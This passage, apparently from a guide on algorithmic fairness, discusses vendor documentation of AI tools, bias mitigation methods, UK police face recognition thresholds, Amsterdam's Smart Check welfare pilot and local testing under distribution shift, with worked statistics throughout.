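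The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, finalised a rule in October 2026 that ends this requirement on 28 December 2026. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, as summarised in its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. It removed only 14, but still dropped the AI attributes. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the information, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal non-discrimination rule. The law firm Reed Smith notes that ONC had also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility in its proposal.

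A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the real readers were the hospital staff who buy AI tools and oversee their safety. This seems a good reply, because a committee choosing between two sepsis alerts can use a table of validation results to reject one, even if a doctor on a night shift can do little with it. The FDA does not review many of these tools as medical devices. From the end of December, a hospital that wants the 31 attributes will have to require them in its contract, and it should ask for them again with each update.

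Virginia state agencies already collect this kind of information when they buy AI, using the *AI Vendor Assessment Plan* from the Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics. The form has fields for the product version, known limitations, false positive and false negative rates by subgroup, and the fairness measure and threshold for each protected characteristic. Agencies also record who ran the bias tests and how the vendor checks updates for new bias. The contract must cover the right to audit the system and to return to an earlier version. For high-risk systems, agencies must have a chance to test an update before it goes live.

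However, the form has no space for the number of people tested in each group or for confidence intervals. An agency could complete it without learning whether a 5% error rate came from 20 people or 20,000. Virginia's guidebook partly makes up for this by telling agencies to require the sample size for each group and to record results after any mitigation.

The guidebook's recommended minimum of 100 people per group is too low, though. Even if the tool should flag all 100 people in each group, comparing two groups would detect a true difference between miss rates of 20% and 25% only about one time in seven. The guidebook also recommends that agencies start from a standard of no statistically significant differences in error rates. With samples this small, most tools with that gap would meet this standard.

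### How complete the documents are in practice

Public documents often leave out the information needed to compare groups. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined the FDA's public summaries for 692 devices. Only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the studies, so at most 3.6% could have given error rates by race or ethnicity. About 18% reported the participants' ages. The vendors may have given the regulator more detail, but a hospital that relies on the summaries will not see it.

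Model cards have similar gaps. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) analysed 32,111 cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most often and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. This suggests that developers find it easier to describe how they built a model than where it fails. Commercial vendors may do better, since many models on the site are experiments or hobby projects.

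Documentation can be incomplete or out of date even when a template is compulsory. Virginia requires agencies to complete a model card for every AI system and submit it to a state registry. Route Fifty's *Virginia's artificial intelligence registry faces transparency challenges, study shows* (2025) reports that agencies did not regularly update the status of their entries, and that some left out uses they were unsure whether to include. A deployer should therefore check the date and version on a card before reading its results.

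### Trade secrets, cost and unknown uses

Vendors often refuse to disclose details, which they claim are trade secrets. The best-known dispute concerned COMPAS, the tool that scores criminal defendants. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant challenged his sentence partly because the vendor, Northpointe, would not reveal how the tool weighed its inputs. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but required reports containing COMPAS scores to warn judges about this secrecy and other limitations.

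The formula matters to a defendant who wants to contest an individual score, but much less for measuring error rates. ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with what defendants did later, without needing the formula. NIST tests face recognition algorithms that vendors submit as compiled software, so it can measure their errors without seeing the source code. A vendor's claim to secrecy is therefore a weak reason for withholding error rates, group sizes or the origin of the test data. Virginia's form gets this partly backwards. It includes a field for the model's parameters, which vendors have an obvious reason to protect, but none for the number of people in each test group, which would reveal almost nothing to a competitor.

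Some details do need protection. If a benefits office published its fraud tool's threshold and inputs, applicants might learn how to avoid a flag. If a vendor published its test cases, developers could tune their products to pass that particular test. Tiered disclosure is a sensible way to deal with this:

- The public sees the intended uses, the results for each group and the known limits.
- The deployer also sees the threshold, the full test reports and the failed tests, under a confidentiality agreement.
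- An independent tester can run the model and inspect the test cases, but may publish only the results.

Virginia's guidebook requires agencies to publish the known biases and limitations of systems that affect the public, though they may consider vendors' competitive concerns when deciding what to include. Agencies' contracts should also secure enough access to the model for bias testing.

Cost is a stronger objection to testing than to documentation. If each of the 11,600 checks in the invented record took three hours, the investigators would need about 35,000 hours. The vendor could run the test only because two cities had already done that work. Documenting the test takes little time by comparison. A small vendor with 300 checked cases can report the counts and the resulting wide intervals, and the deployer can then decide whether that is enough.

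Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports an official savings estimate of $1.55 billion. This estimate covers the whole US rule, including the 14 criteria unrelated to the AI attributes, so it does not show how much the documentation costs. If the attributes are removed, some of the vendors' costs will move to hospitals, which will each have to request and check the same information.

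Vendors also say, correctly, that they cannot know how every buyer will use a tool, or on whom. Documenting tests in two cities does not replace testing in a third. But vendors can report results at several thresholds, for buyers who choose different ones, and list the uses and populations they have not tested.

The vendor can also supply a test kit containing a locked copy of the tool, which runs on the deployer's computers, scores its past cases and counts the errors in each group. This lets the deployer test the tool without showing the vendor personal data or seeing the source code. Under Virginia's guidebook, agencies are to require some method for running their own bias tests and to treat a vendor's failure to provide the required information as a red flag. The deployer still has to supply the group records and correctly decided cases that the kit needs to count errors.

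## Checking that a mitigation works

A vendor that finds a gap between groups will usually try to reduce it and then report the result. In the invented record above, retraining the benefits tool reduced false positives among women born abroad but increased missed cases. A vendor that reported only the false positives would hide that increase. A deployer therefore needs both error rates for every group, before and after the change, at the threshold it will use.

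The test also needs fresh cases that nobody used to train the model or choose the mitigation. Suppose a vendor tries ten versions of a model, all with a true gap of 8 percentage points, and each measured gap has a standard error of 5 points. If the chance errors are independent, the lowest measured gap will average about 0.3 points. The vendor may pick that version in good faith, but its gap on new cases will still be about 8 points. The old and new versions should both run on the same fresh cases, so that a change in the people tested isn't mistaken for an improvement.

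### Changing the data or the training

Reweighting makes some training cases count for more than others. Suppose a city trains a model on 1,000 past applications. Staff marked 28% of the applicants as worth investigating, including 20% of those born in the country and 40% of those born abroad. A common method weights the cases so that marked applicants make up 28% of each group's total weight.

| | Actual cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
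|---|---|---|---|
| Born in the country, marked | 120 | 1.4 | 168 |
| Born in the country, not marked | 480 | 0.9 | 432 |
| Born abroad, marked | 160 | 0.7 | 112 |
| Born abroad, not marked | 240 | 1.2 | 288 |

Suppose the model's data doesn't include country of birth but does include whether people moved house recently. The recent movers are 100 people born in the country, of whom staff marked 20, and 200 born abroad, of whom staff marked 80. These rates match those for each group as a whole, so moving house helps the model only as a clue to country of birth. Without weights, the model gives recent movers a risk of 33% (100 out of 300) and everyone else 26%. At a threshold of 30%, it flags half of the people born abroad and a sixth of those born in the country. With the weights, both risks are 28%, so moving house no longer affects the prediction.

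Reweighting removes some of the staff's bias if they were too quick to suspect migrants. But if their marks were accurate, the model has lost real information and will probably miss more cases among people born abroad. Testing the change therefore requires better ground truth than those marks. Even a good result may not last. After Amsterdam reweighted Smart Check's training data, the gap reversed in the live pilot.

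Adding training data helps when the existing data includes too few people from a group. A vendor can check this by training on increasing amounts of data from that group and measuring whether the group's error rates keep falling on cases not used in training. More data will not help if the labels are wrong, because the new labels will be wrong in the same way. Adding data for one group can also raise error rates for others, so the vendor has to retest every group.

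Developers can also constrain training so that the software looks for the model with the fewest errors among those whose false positive rates differ between groups by no more than, say, 2 percentage points. Training can meet this limit by raising the better-off group's false positive rate. If rates of 10% and 16% become 15% and 16%, the gap falls from 6 points to 1, but neither group is better off. Separate constraints on sex and country of birth can also leave women born abroad worse off than before. Because the software enforces the limit on the training cases, the gap may be wider on new ones.

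### Changing the threshold

Raising the threshold for everyone reduces false positives in every group or leaves them unchanged, but the tool then misses more of the people it should flag. The extra misses may fall mostly on one group, so a deployer also has to compare false negative rates.

Using a separate threshold for each group can bring error rates closer together, but precision may fall, as it did for group B in the earlier example of a calibrated score. A vendor also has to choose the thresholds on one set of cases and test them on another, because a threshold fitted to a small group partly fits random variation in the data.

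Separate thresholds are legally difficult because they treat two people with the same score differently depending on their group. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In Britain, treating someone less favourably because of race or sex is direct discrimination, and a good motive generally does not excuse it. Separate thresholds are also difficult to apply in face recognition because police don't know who is in the picture, so the software would have to estimate the person's group before choosing a threshold.

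### Filtering the inputs

An input quality filter rejects cases that the system is likely to get wrong, such as blurred photographs. This can reduce errors but also hide them. Suppose a filter rejects 5 of 100 photographs from one group and 20 of 100 from another, and the software then finds 95% of the remaining people in both. The vendor could report equal performance, yet the software found 90% of all the people in the first group and 76% in the second. A fair test counts the rejected images as misses. In its test of the British police software, the National Physical Laboratory similarly treated an image that the software could not process as a search with no result.

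A filter on new images also doesn't fix poor photographs already in a database. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports a warning from Scotland's biometrics commissioner and police inspectorate that a "sizeable portion" of custody images from 2019 to 2024 were unusable for forensic face recognition.

### Adding a human reviewer

Organisations often cite human review as the safeguard against any remaining bias. Reviewers can correct errors, as clinicians did in the US Medicare trial described earlier, although its figures are not broken down by group. But people can also add a disparity, as staff at the Dutch student finance agency may have done when they chose which students to visit.

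Reviewers who are equally careful with every group leave the relative gap in error rates unchanged. Suppose face recognition software returns a wrong match in 10% of searches for one group and 0.1% for another, and reviewers reject nine out of ten wrong matches in each. The rates fall to 1% and 0.01%, so far fewer people are harmed, but the first group's rate is still 100 times as high. To close the gap, reviewers would have to be much better at rejecting wrong matches in the first group, which is hard because the software has already picked out the faces that look most alike.

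A deployer can measure the effect of human review by mixing in cases whose correct answers it already knows, without telling reviewers which ones they are. It can then compare each group's error rates before and after review. Reviewers should not have seen these cases before, because they may remember the answers.

### The Police National Database

British police tried a higher threshold and then abandoned it. The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody images, which are photographs of people in detention. Police search it about 25,000 times a month using still images from sources such as CCTV or phones, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). Cognitec's software returns a list of similar faces, and a trained operator looks through them and passes any likely match to an investigating officer. A wrong match harms the person whose custody image comes up, who is usually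 of the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the image police searched with.

The National Physical Laboratory tested this software on photographs of the same 401 people as in its Corsight test, against about 180,000 custody images. The table shows the effect of raising the threshold.

| | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPIR, white people | 2.4% | 0.04% | 0% | 0% |
| FPIR, Asian people | 18.6% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0% |
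| FPIR, Black people | 23.7% | 5.5% | 0.6% | 0% |
| FPIR, Black women | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0% |
| TPIR, white people | 99.1% | 98.7% | 96.9% | 91.3% |
| TPIR, Asian people | 100% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| TPIR, Black people | 99.5% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 86.9% |
| TPIR, Black men | 99.5% | 98.9% | 95.3% | 83.0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed the gap between groups in false positives but created one in correct matches, with Black men matched correctly least often. A threshold of 0.85 looks like a reasonable compromise. It removed nearly nine-tenths of the false positives for Black women, while the overall true positive identification rate fell only from 99.0% to 97.4%. However, the test used mostly good photographs, and police often have worse ones.

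The minister Sarah Jones told Parliament in *Police* (2026) that the Home Office received draft findings in March 2024. Wilding and Boffey use internal police documents to describe what happened next in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. The council acknowledged in its documents that this significantly reduced the bias by race, age and gender. But the share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

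The police argued that they had lost useful leads because of the higher threshold. According to the documents, forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". The police lead for the database later said, in a statement carried by DESIblitz, that the reversal was "not taken lightly" and was meant to protect the public from people who could cause harm. This argument is serious because a missed match can leave a violent offender unidentified. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, replied that convenience was a weak reason for overriding fundamental rights and that wrong matches also waste police time.

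The fall from 56% to 14% cannot settle this dispute. A search that returns only the wrong person counts as a possible match, so the figure would fall even if the new threshold removed only errors. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7 percentage points of correct matches. The police probably lost more because their images are worse, but the published figures do not separate lost correct matches from wrong ones avoided. The council could have measured the loss by rerunning past searches at both thresholds, using cases where other evidence had since established who the person was.

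Few people outside the police and government knew about any of this. Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, and the laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025, but the Home Office did not publish it until 4 December 2025. The next day, the ICO, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before. It was disappointed not to have been told sooner, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

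The police and Home Office have not disclosed the current threshold. The Home Office has said that, at the operational setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the overall TPIR reaches 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 or below, where the FPIR for Black women is 9.9% or more. The FPIR in police use could be higher still, because the police database is about 100 times as large as the test list and so contains more lookalikes.

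### Relying on officers to catch the errors

With the lower threshold back in place, the main protection against wrong matches was human review. The police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office said a trained operator and an investigating officer check every possible match. The laboratory had excluded human review from its test, so its results could not show whether these checks removed the disparity.

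In November 2026 the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, reported on how the checks worked in practice. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence, which they had to back up with other enquiries before acting. Others knew but made too few enquiries. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Users also searched with blurred images and images showing several faces. The inspectors did not say how often reviewers rejected wrong matches for each group, but their findings make it hard to assume that review cancels out the software's bias.

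By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from these searches. This is weak reassurance, because nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a wrong match. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), by the face recognition vendor CaraComp, notes that inspectors also found police did not always record their searches. Without a record, someone could become a suspect and never learn why.

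### The replacement algorithm

Replacing the software could reduce both kinds of error at once. The police were using a 2020 version of Cognitec's software, which the vendor had since updated several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office instead bought an algorithm from another vendor, Idemia.

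The National Physical Laboratory tested Idemia's algorithm on the same photographs and a list of about the same size. In its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), every correct match scored at least 3981 and no wrong match scored above 3051. Any threshold between those scores gave a true positive identification rate (TPIR) of 100% and a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0% for every group.

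Idemia's algorithm also did better than Cognitec's at settings where it made mistakes. At an overall FPIR of 2.0%, its FPIR was 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for white women. Cognitec's software, at an overall FPIR of 2.7%, had rates of 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for white women. But at a very high threshold, Idemia's algorithm found 90.2% of Black women and 98.3% of Asian men, so the choice of setting still matters.

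The perfect result needs to be confirmed on new data, because the laboratory identified the safe range of thresholds from the same photographs on which it reported the perfect scores. Only 60 of the people were Black women, so by the rule of three, up to 5% of Black women could set off a false match in such a test. The safe range would also shrink from both ends in real searches, because blurred images lower the scores of correct matches and a list of 19 million faces raises the highest score for a wrong match. A better test would fix the threshold at, say, 3500 and then use new people, typical police images and a much longer list.

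The Home Office first planned to try the algorithm in police work in early 2026. In March, Jones said in another answer, *Police* (2026), that this would happen "in the coming months". The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, describes an unnamed new algorithm, almost certainly Idemia's, as "without bias". That is a much broader claim than the laboratory's finding of no differences within a range of thresholds on one set of photographs. The announcement gives no results from police trials. It says forces will be able to roll out the algorithm from 2027, so it was not yet in general use.

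## Why results may not carry over to a new population

The laboratory tested Idemia's algorithm on one set of mostly good photographs, but police will use it on many worse ones. This change can create a gap in error rates between groups even if the software stays the same, because each group's error rate is an average over different kinds of cases.

### The same model, a different mix of cases

Suppose a benefits tool makes errors on 5% of applications with clear records and 25% of those with poor records, such as missing payslips. These rates are the same for groups A and B. In the validation data, 90% of each group's applications have clear records, so the error rate for each group is

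0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 7%.

The vendor truthfully reports no gap. But in the city that buys the tool, many people in group B arrived recently and lack documents, so only 50% of their applications have clear records. Group B's error rate there is

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 25% = 15%.

Group A has the same mix of clear and poor records as before, so its error rate stays at 7%. The model has not changed, and for each type of record its error rate is still the same for both groups. But people in group B are now more than twice as likely to get a wrong result. The vendor's figures by group did not show that this could happen, but separate figures for clear and poor records would have.

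The same arithmetic applies to a tool's overall error rate, which is an average over groups. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) gives the example of a health model trained on data in which 10% of patients are from a minority group, then used in a region where 30% are. If the model made errors on 5% of majority patients and 15% of minority patients, its overall error rate would rise from 6% to 8%, although neither group's rate had changed. Reporting results by group solves that problem, but it doesn't help when the mix of people within a group changes.

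### Which measures each shift disturbs

A change in the mix of cases is only one kind of distribution shift. The table assumes that each shift happens alone.

| What changes | Example | Measures that can change | Measures that should hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of cases | More applications have poor records | False positive and false negative rates, precision, share flagged | Error rate for each kind of case; calibration, if scores are accurate for each kind |
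| Base rate | Fewer applications warrant investigation, but those that do look the same as before | Precision, calibration, share flagged | False positive and false negative rates |
| Link between inputs and outcomes | A new rule allows more savings, so high savings no longer suggest a problem | Both error rates, precision, calibration | Share flagged |
| Equipment or recording practice | A new form records missing answers as zero | All of them | None for certain |

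Base rates can have a large effect on precision. The tool in the earlier example of two groups of 1,000 had a precision of 67% in the group where 20% of people should be flagged. With the same error rates, its precision would be only 20% in a group where 3% should be flagged.

A change in the link between inputs and outcomes is the hardest to notice, because the tool keeps flagging the same people. A deployer that only compares how often the tool flags each group will see nothing unusual. How investigators record outcomes can also affect the ground truth. If they start to count small mistakes as fraud, the measured error rates change even though every flag stays the same.

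*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) sets out conditions that guarantee a gap will carry over. The gap in the share flagged carries over if each group's inputs have the same distribution as before. The gap in error rates carries over if, within each group, the inputs have the same distribution as before both among people who should be flagged and among people who should not. The benefits example does not meet these conditions, because group B's records got worse.

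Shifts also tend to occur together. Schrouff and colleagues give the example of a new medical device that produces different images and is more available to some groups of patients, who may be healthier or sicker than the rest. The images, the patients and the frequency of disease then change at the same time.

### Adjusting the vendor's results to the local mix

A deployer that knows its own mix of cases can recalculate the vendor's results for it. This reweights the test results and leaves the model alone, unlike the reweighting of training data described earlier. The formula is the one used above:

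local error rate = sum, over all kinds of case, of (local share × error rate in validation).

The deployer can get the same result by giving each validation case a weight equal to its kind's local share divided by that kind's share in validation. For group B, a clear record gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56, and a poor one gets 0.5 ÷ 0.1, or 5. To calculate a false negative rate, the deployer divides the total weight of the missed cases by the total weight of all cases the tool should have flagged.

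Large weights make the result less certain. The effective sample size, which is roughly the number of unweighted cases that would give the same precision, is

(sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights).

If the vendor tested 1,000 applications from group B, 900 clear and 100 poor, the effective sample size after weighting is only 360. The 95% interval widens from about 5.4% to 8.6% around the original 7%, to about 11% to 19% around the new 15%, because half of the weighted result depends on 100 cases. Asiaee and Aryan find the same trade-off in training, where weighting partway towards the local mix can produce a better model than weighting all the way when data is limited. A report of test results should still use the full weights and show the wide interval, since the deployer wants to know about its own applicants.

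Reweighting also needs overlap, meaning that every kind of local case must appear in the validation data. The invented record in an earlier section had no paper applications, so reweighting it cannot give an error rate for them. If 10% of a city's applications arrive on paper and the reweighted error rate for the rest is 8%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 7.2%, if the tool makes no errors on paper applications, to 17.2%, if it gets them all wrong.

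Even with perfect overlap, reweighting fails if the link between inputs and outcomes is different in the new population. Suppose local clerks omit different information from poor records, so that the tool gets 40% of those records wrong rather than 25%. Group B's true error rate is then 22.5%, but the reweighted figure is still 15%. The deployer can detect this only by establishing the right answers for some local cases.

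### What the deployer can bound without right answers

A deployer can count how many people in each group the tool flags before it knows the correct answer for any individual case. If the deployer also has an upper limit on how many should be flagged, it can calculate a minimum number of false positives.

Suppose the tool flags 30% of group B and 15% of group A, and evidence from elsewhere shows that at most 10% of either group should be flagged. Then the tool wrongly flags at least 20 of every 100 people in group B, even if it catches everyone it should. The table gives the most extreme values that fit these figures.

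| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 15% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 6% to 17% | 22% to 33% |
| Precision | 0% to 67% | 0% to 33% |
| False negative rate | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |

The two ranges for the false positive rate do not overlap, so the deployer knows, without having investigated anyone, that the tool wrongly flags group B more often. But the deployer has learned nothing about missed cases. The 10% limit must also be reliable for each group separately, and a single citywide figure would not establish that.

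### Experiments on moving a model

Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to recognise 26 common skin conditions, plus an "other" category, on 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service in two US states. They then tested it on 1,924 further US cases and 1,843 from Colombia, counting an answer as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on the US cases and 12.86 points on the Colombian ones. They trained the model ten times, so chance variation in training is unlikely to explain the larger difference in Colombia, but all ten versions were tested on the same Colombian cases.

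The Colombian patients were older than the US patients. To find out what else had changed, the researchers weighted the two datasets to have the same ages and sexes, then compared how common each condition was. Three of the 27 categories still differed significantly. After they balanced the conditions too, the images still differed. For example, older women with a certain type of growth had a median of three photographs per case in the US and five in Colombia. The patients, the conditions and the images had all shifted, which violated every assumption that would guarantee the results carry over. A hospital could run the same tests on a fairly small local sample, as long as the cases in it have diagnoses.

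Their other experiment stayed within one US hospital. They took the records of 17,641 patients in general intensive care units and trained a model on 80% of them to predict who would stay more than three days. They then tested it on another 10% of those patients and on 10,442 patients in the heart units. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both tests, but patients aged 45 to 64 were among those the model served worse in the general units and among those it served better in the heart units. A deployer therefore needs to check which group is worse off as well as the size of the gap.

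Methods for reducing bias can also fail to transfer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied models for chest X-rays, skin images and eye images in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. Some training methods reduced gaps between groups on data similar to the training data, but the models with the best balance between performance and fairness on that data were often not the best on data from elsewhere. Models that encoded less information about patients' demographics tended to have smaller gaps in new settings.

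A later skin cancer study shows how easily a shift in base rates can look like a failure of the model. In *Predictive Representativity*, Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (2025) trained five standard image models on HAM10000, a widely used set of 10,015 images from Australia and Austria, and tested them on 165 images from Bogotá. They proposed that a model carries over to a new population only if its performance for each group stays within a set distance of its overall performance. The models did badly by this standard. ResNet50, for example, had a precision of 90% on lighter skin and 48% on darker skin, and the researchers concluded that the training data were racially biased.

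The published percentages imply the following counts for that model.

| | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant growths | 79 | 19 |
| Malignant, found by the model | 70 (89%) | 15 (79%) |
| Benign growths | 28 | 39 |
| Benign, wrongly flagged | 8 (29%) | 16 (41%) |
| Precision | 90% | 48% |

Three-quarters of the images of lighter skin showed a malignant growth, but only a third of those of darker skin did. With the same error rates on darker skin as on lighter skin, the model's precision on darker skin would still have been only 60%. The difference in base rates therefore accounts for roughly 30 points of the 42-point gap in precision.

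The model did worse on darker skin in both kinds of error, so the remaining gap may well be real, but neither difference was statistically significant. With only 19 malignant growths on darker skin, the rate of missed cancers there could be anywhere from about 10 percentage points lower than on lighter skin to 29 points higher. HAM10000 doesn't record skin tone, so nobody could measure the gap in the original population and see whether it grew. The clearest sign of a problem with transfer was a rise in missed cancers that affected both groups. ResNet50 missed 0.6% of malignant growths in its original test and 13% in Bogotá.

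### Amsterdam's Smart Check

These experiments all used stored medical data. Evidence from public services is scarcer. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of five years of decisions at a public employment agency, notes how little is known about how deployed systems behave in public services. Amsterdam's welfare tool is an exception. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city gave journalists its models and documents, but privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' data.

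The city wanted Smart Check to send investigators fewer applications, and a higher share with errors. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city projected that the tool would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which lets staff see how much each input adds to a score. Its 15 inputs included applicants' assets, previous benefits and number of addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity.

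For its first realistic test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

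The city then reweighted the training data, much as in the earlier example of applicants born in the country and abroad, but this time the two groups were people with Western and non-Western nationalities. After retraining, the share of people wrongly flagged was almost the same in both groups. Accuracy also improved by 20% in internal tests, and the city went ahead with a live pilot.

There were already warning signs. The city had corrected only for nationality, and de Zwart, the adviser who opposed the project, pointed out that the model could still treat migrant women unfairly. Lighthouse Reports later found that retraining had widened the gap in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, as well as the gap in false positives between full-time parents and people without children, which the city had not compared. Simulations in *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) show that this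 method does the most harm to small groups with high base rates, and that overall accuracy and comparisons of selection rates do not reveal that harm.

The pilot ran nearly 1,600 applications through the corrected model, from April to July 2023 according to the Algorithm Register, or from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. This time the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. It also wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and people with children more often than people without. It increased investigations instead of reducing them, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted one.

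A shift in base rates probably explains the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was therefore too low, which the city could have fixed easily, but raising the threshold might not have fixed the reversal between groups.

Nobody has established what caused the reversal. The test applications dated from the pandemic, when different people may have needed welfare. Investigators may also have judged cases differently once their findings had consequences. And the city seems to have checked its correction on the same applications that had revealed the bias, which would have made the correction look more effective than it was.

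### How much of the reversal could be chance

Lighthouse Reports' written account gives no raw counts for the pilot, so any answer depends on assumptions. The table assumes 800 women and 800 men and shows what a 22% higher rate for women would mean at three levels of wrongful flagging.

| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all men and all women | Gap in points | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
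| 10% and 12.2% | 2.2 | −0.9 to 5.3 | 0.16 |
| 18% and 22% | 4.0 | 0.1 to 7.9 | 0.05 |
| 30% and 36.6% | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 | 0.005 |

The middle row is a reasonable guess, because the first version of the model wrongly flagged 14% of Dutch and 18% of non-Dutch applicants, and the pilot flagged too many people. If that guess is right, the gap between women and men is about as large as chance alone would plausibly produce.

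The account doesn't include a figure for the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the pilot. If a third of applicants were non-Dutch and the tool wrongly flagged about 20% of everyone, a gap of less than about 4 percentage points would not be statistically significant. The city had deliberately removed most of the original gap, so only the change from almost no gap to one in the opposite direction needs explaining. Even if the correction had worked perfectly, a new sample would have shown Dutch applicants slightly worse off about half the time.

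On the other hand, Lighthouse Reports compared applicants in eight ways and found that most of the gaps had reversed. This makes pure chance a less likely explanation, though not by as much as it seems, because the comparisons overlap. For instance, three use different age limits and two are about nationality. Chance could plausibly explain any one of the smaller gaps, but probably not the whole pattern.

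The project manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" say that the tool was not discriminating. That is a fair reading of the data and close to the verdict of "insufficient information" in an equivalence test. He and others wanted about 12 more months of testing. At the pilot's pace, that would have added roughly 6,400 applications and, if the middle row is right, narrowed the interval for the gap between women and men to about 2 to 6 points. The city would also have spent that year carrying out real investigations prompted by a tool that flagged too many people.

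In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the Amsterdam official in charge of social affairs, told the city council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultants Deloitte, and it shelved the project in autumn 2024. Caseworkers went back to screening applications, even though the city's analysis had found the caseworkers biased against women and Dutch nationals. Groot Wassink announced a trial in a 2024 letter to the council, the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*. The trial would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to find out whether bias plays a part.

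## Testing a system where it will be used

Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 real applications through its model before it learned that its correction had failed. A deployer can find such problems earlier by testing a system on its own cases before anyone acts on the results. This testing is needed even if the system has performed well elsewhere. The Metropolitan Police in London and South Wales Police already knew from NIST's tests that their face recognition algorithm performed well, according to *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023). They still tested it with the National Physical Laboratory under the conditions in which officers would use it.

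### A local test, step by step

Suppose a hospital is considering a tool that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The worst error is a missed case, so the hospital decides to compare false negative rates. It is most worried about patients who need an interpreter, because staff may record their symptoms less fully.

Before it sees any results, the hospital writes down the threshold and the largest gap in miss rates between groups that it will accept, say 10 percentage points. It will use the equivalence test described earlier, introducing the tool if it passes and rejecting it if it fails. If the result is "insufficient information", the test continues until a fixed end date. If the tool has not passed by then, the hospital does not buy it. The hospital also needs a limit on the miss rate itself, because a tool that misses 60% of cases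 in both groups has no gap.

The tool then runs on current patients with its warnings hidden from staff. If staff saw the warnings, they would treat flagged patients sooner and prevent some cases of sepsis, which would make correct warnings look like false alarms. Patients receive the same care as before, so hiding the warnings is usually defensible. The hospital should still decide in advance what to do if early results suggest that the tool catches many cases staff miss.

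The smaller group determines how long this takes. If the tool misses 20% of cases in both groups, the hospital needs about 270 sepsis patients in each to have an 80% chance of showing that the gap is below 10 points. With 400 interpreter patients a month, of whom 5% develop sepsis, that takes almost 14 months. Accepting a gap of up to 15 points would cut the time to about six months. Running the test jointly with a similar hospital would roughly halve the time, but the result would describe the two hospitals together.

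Two doctors who have not seen the tool's warnings review the patients' records to decide who had sepsis. Using the diagnosis on the discharge form would be quicker, but staff may overlook sepsis more often in patients they cannot talk to easily. The form would then leave out cases that the tool also missed.

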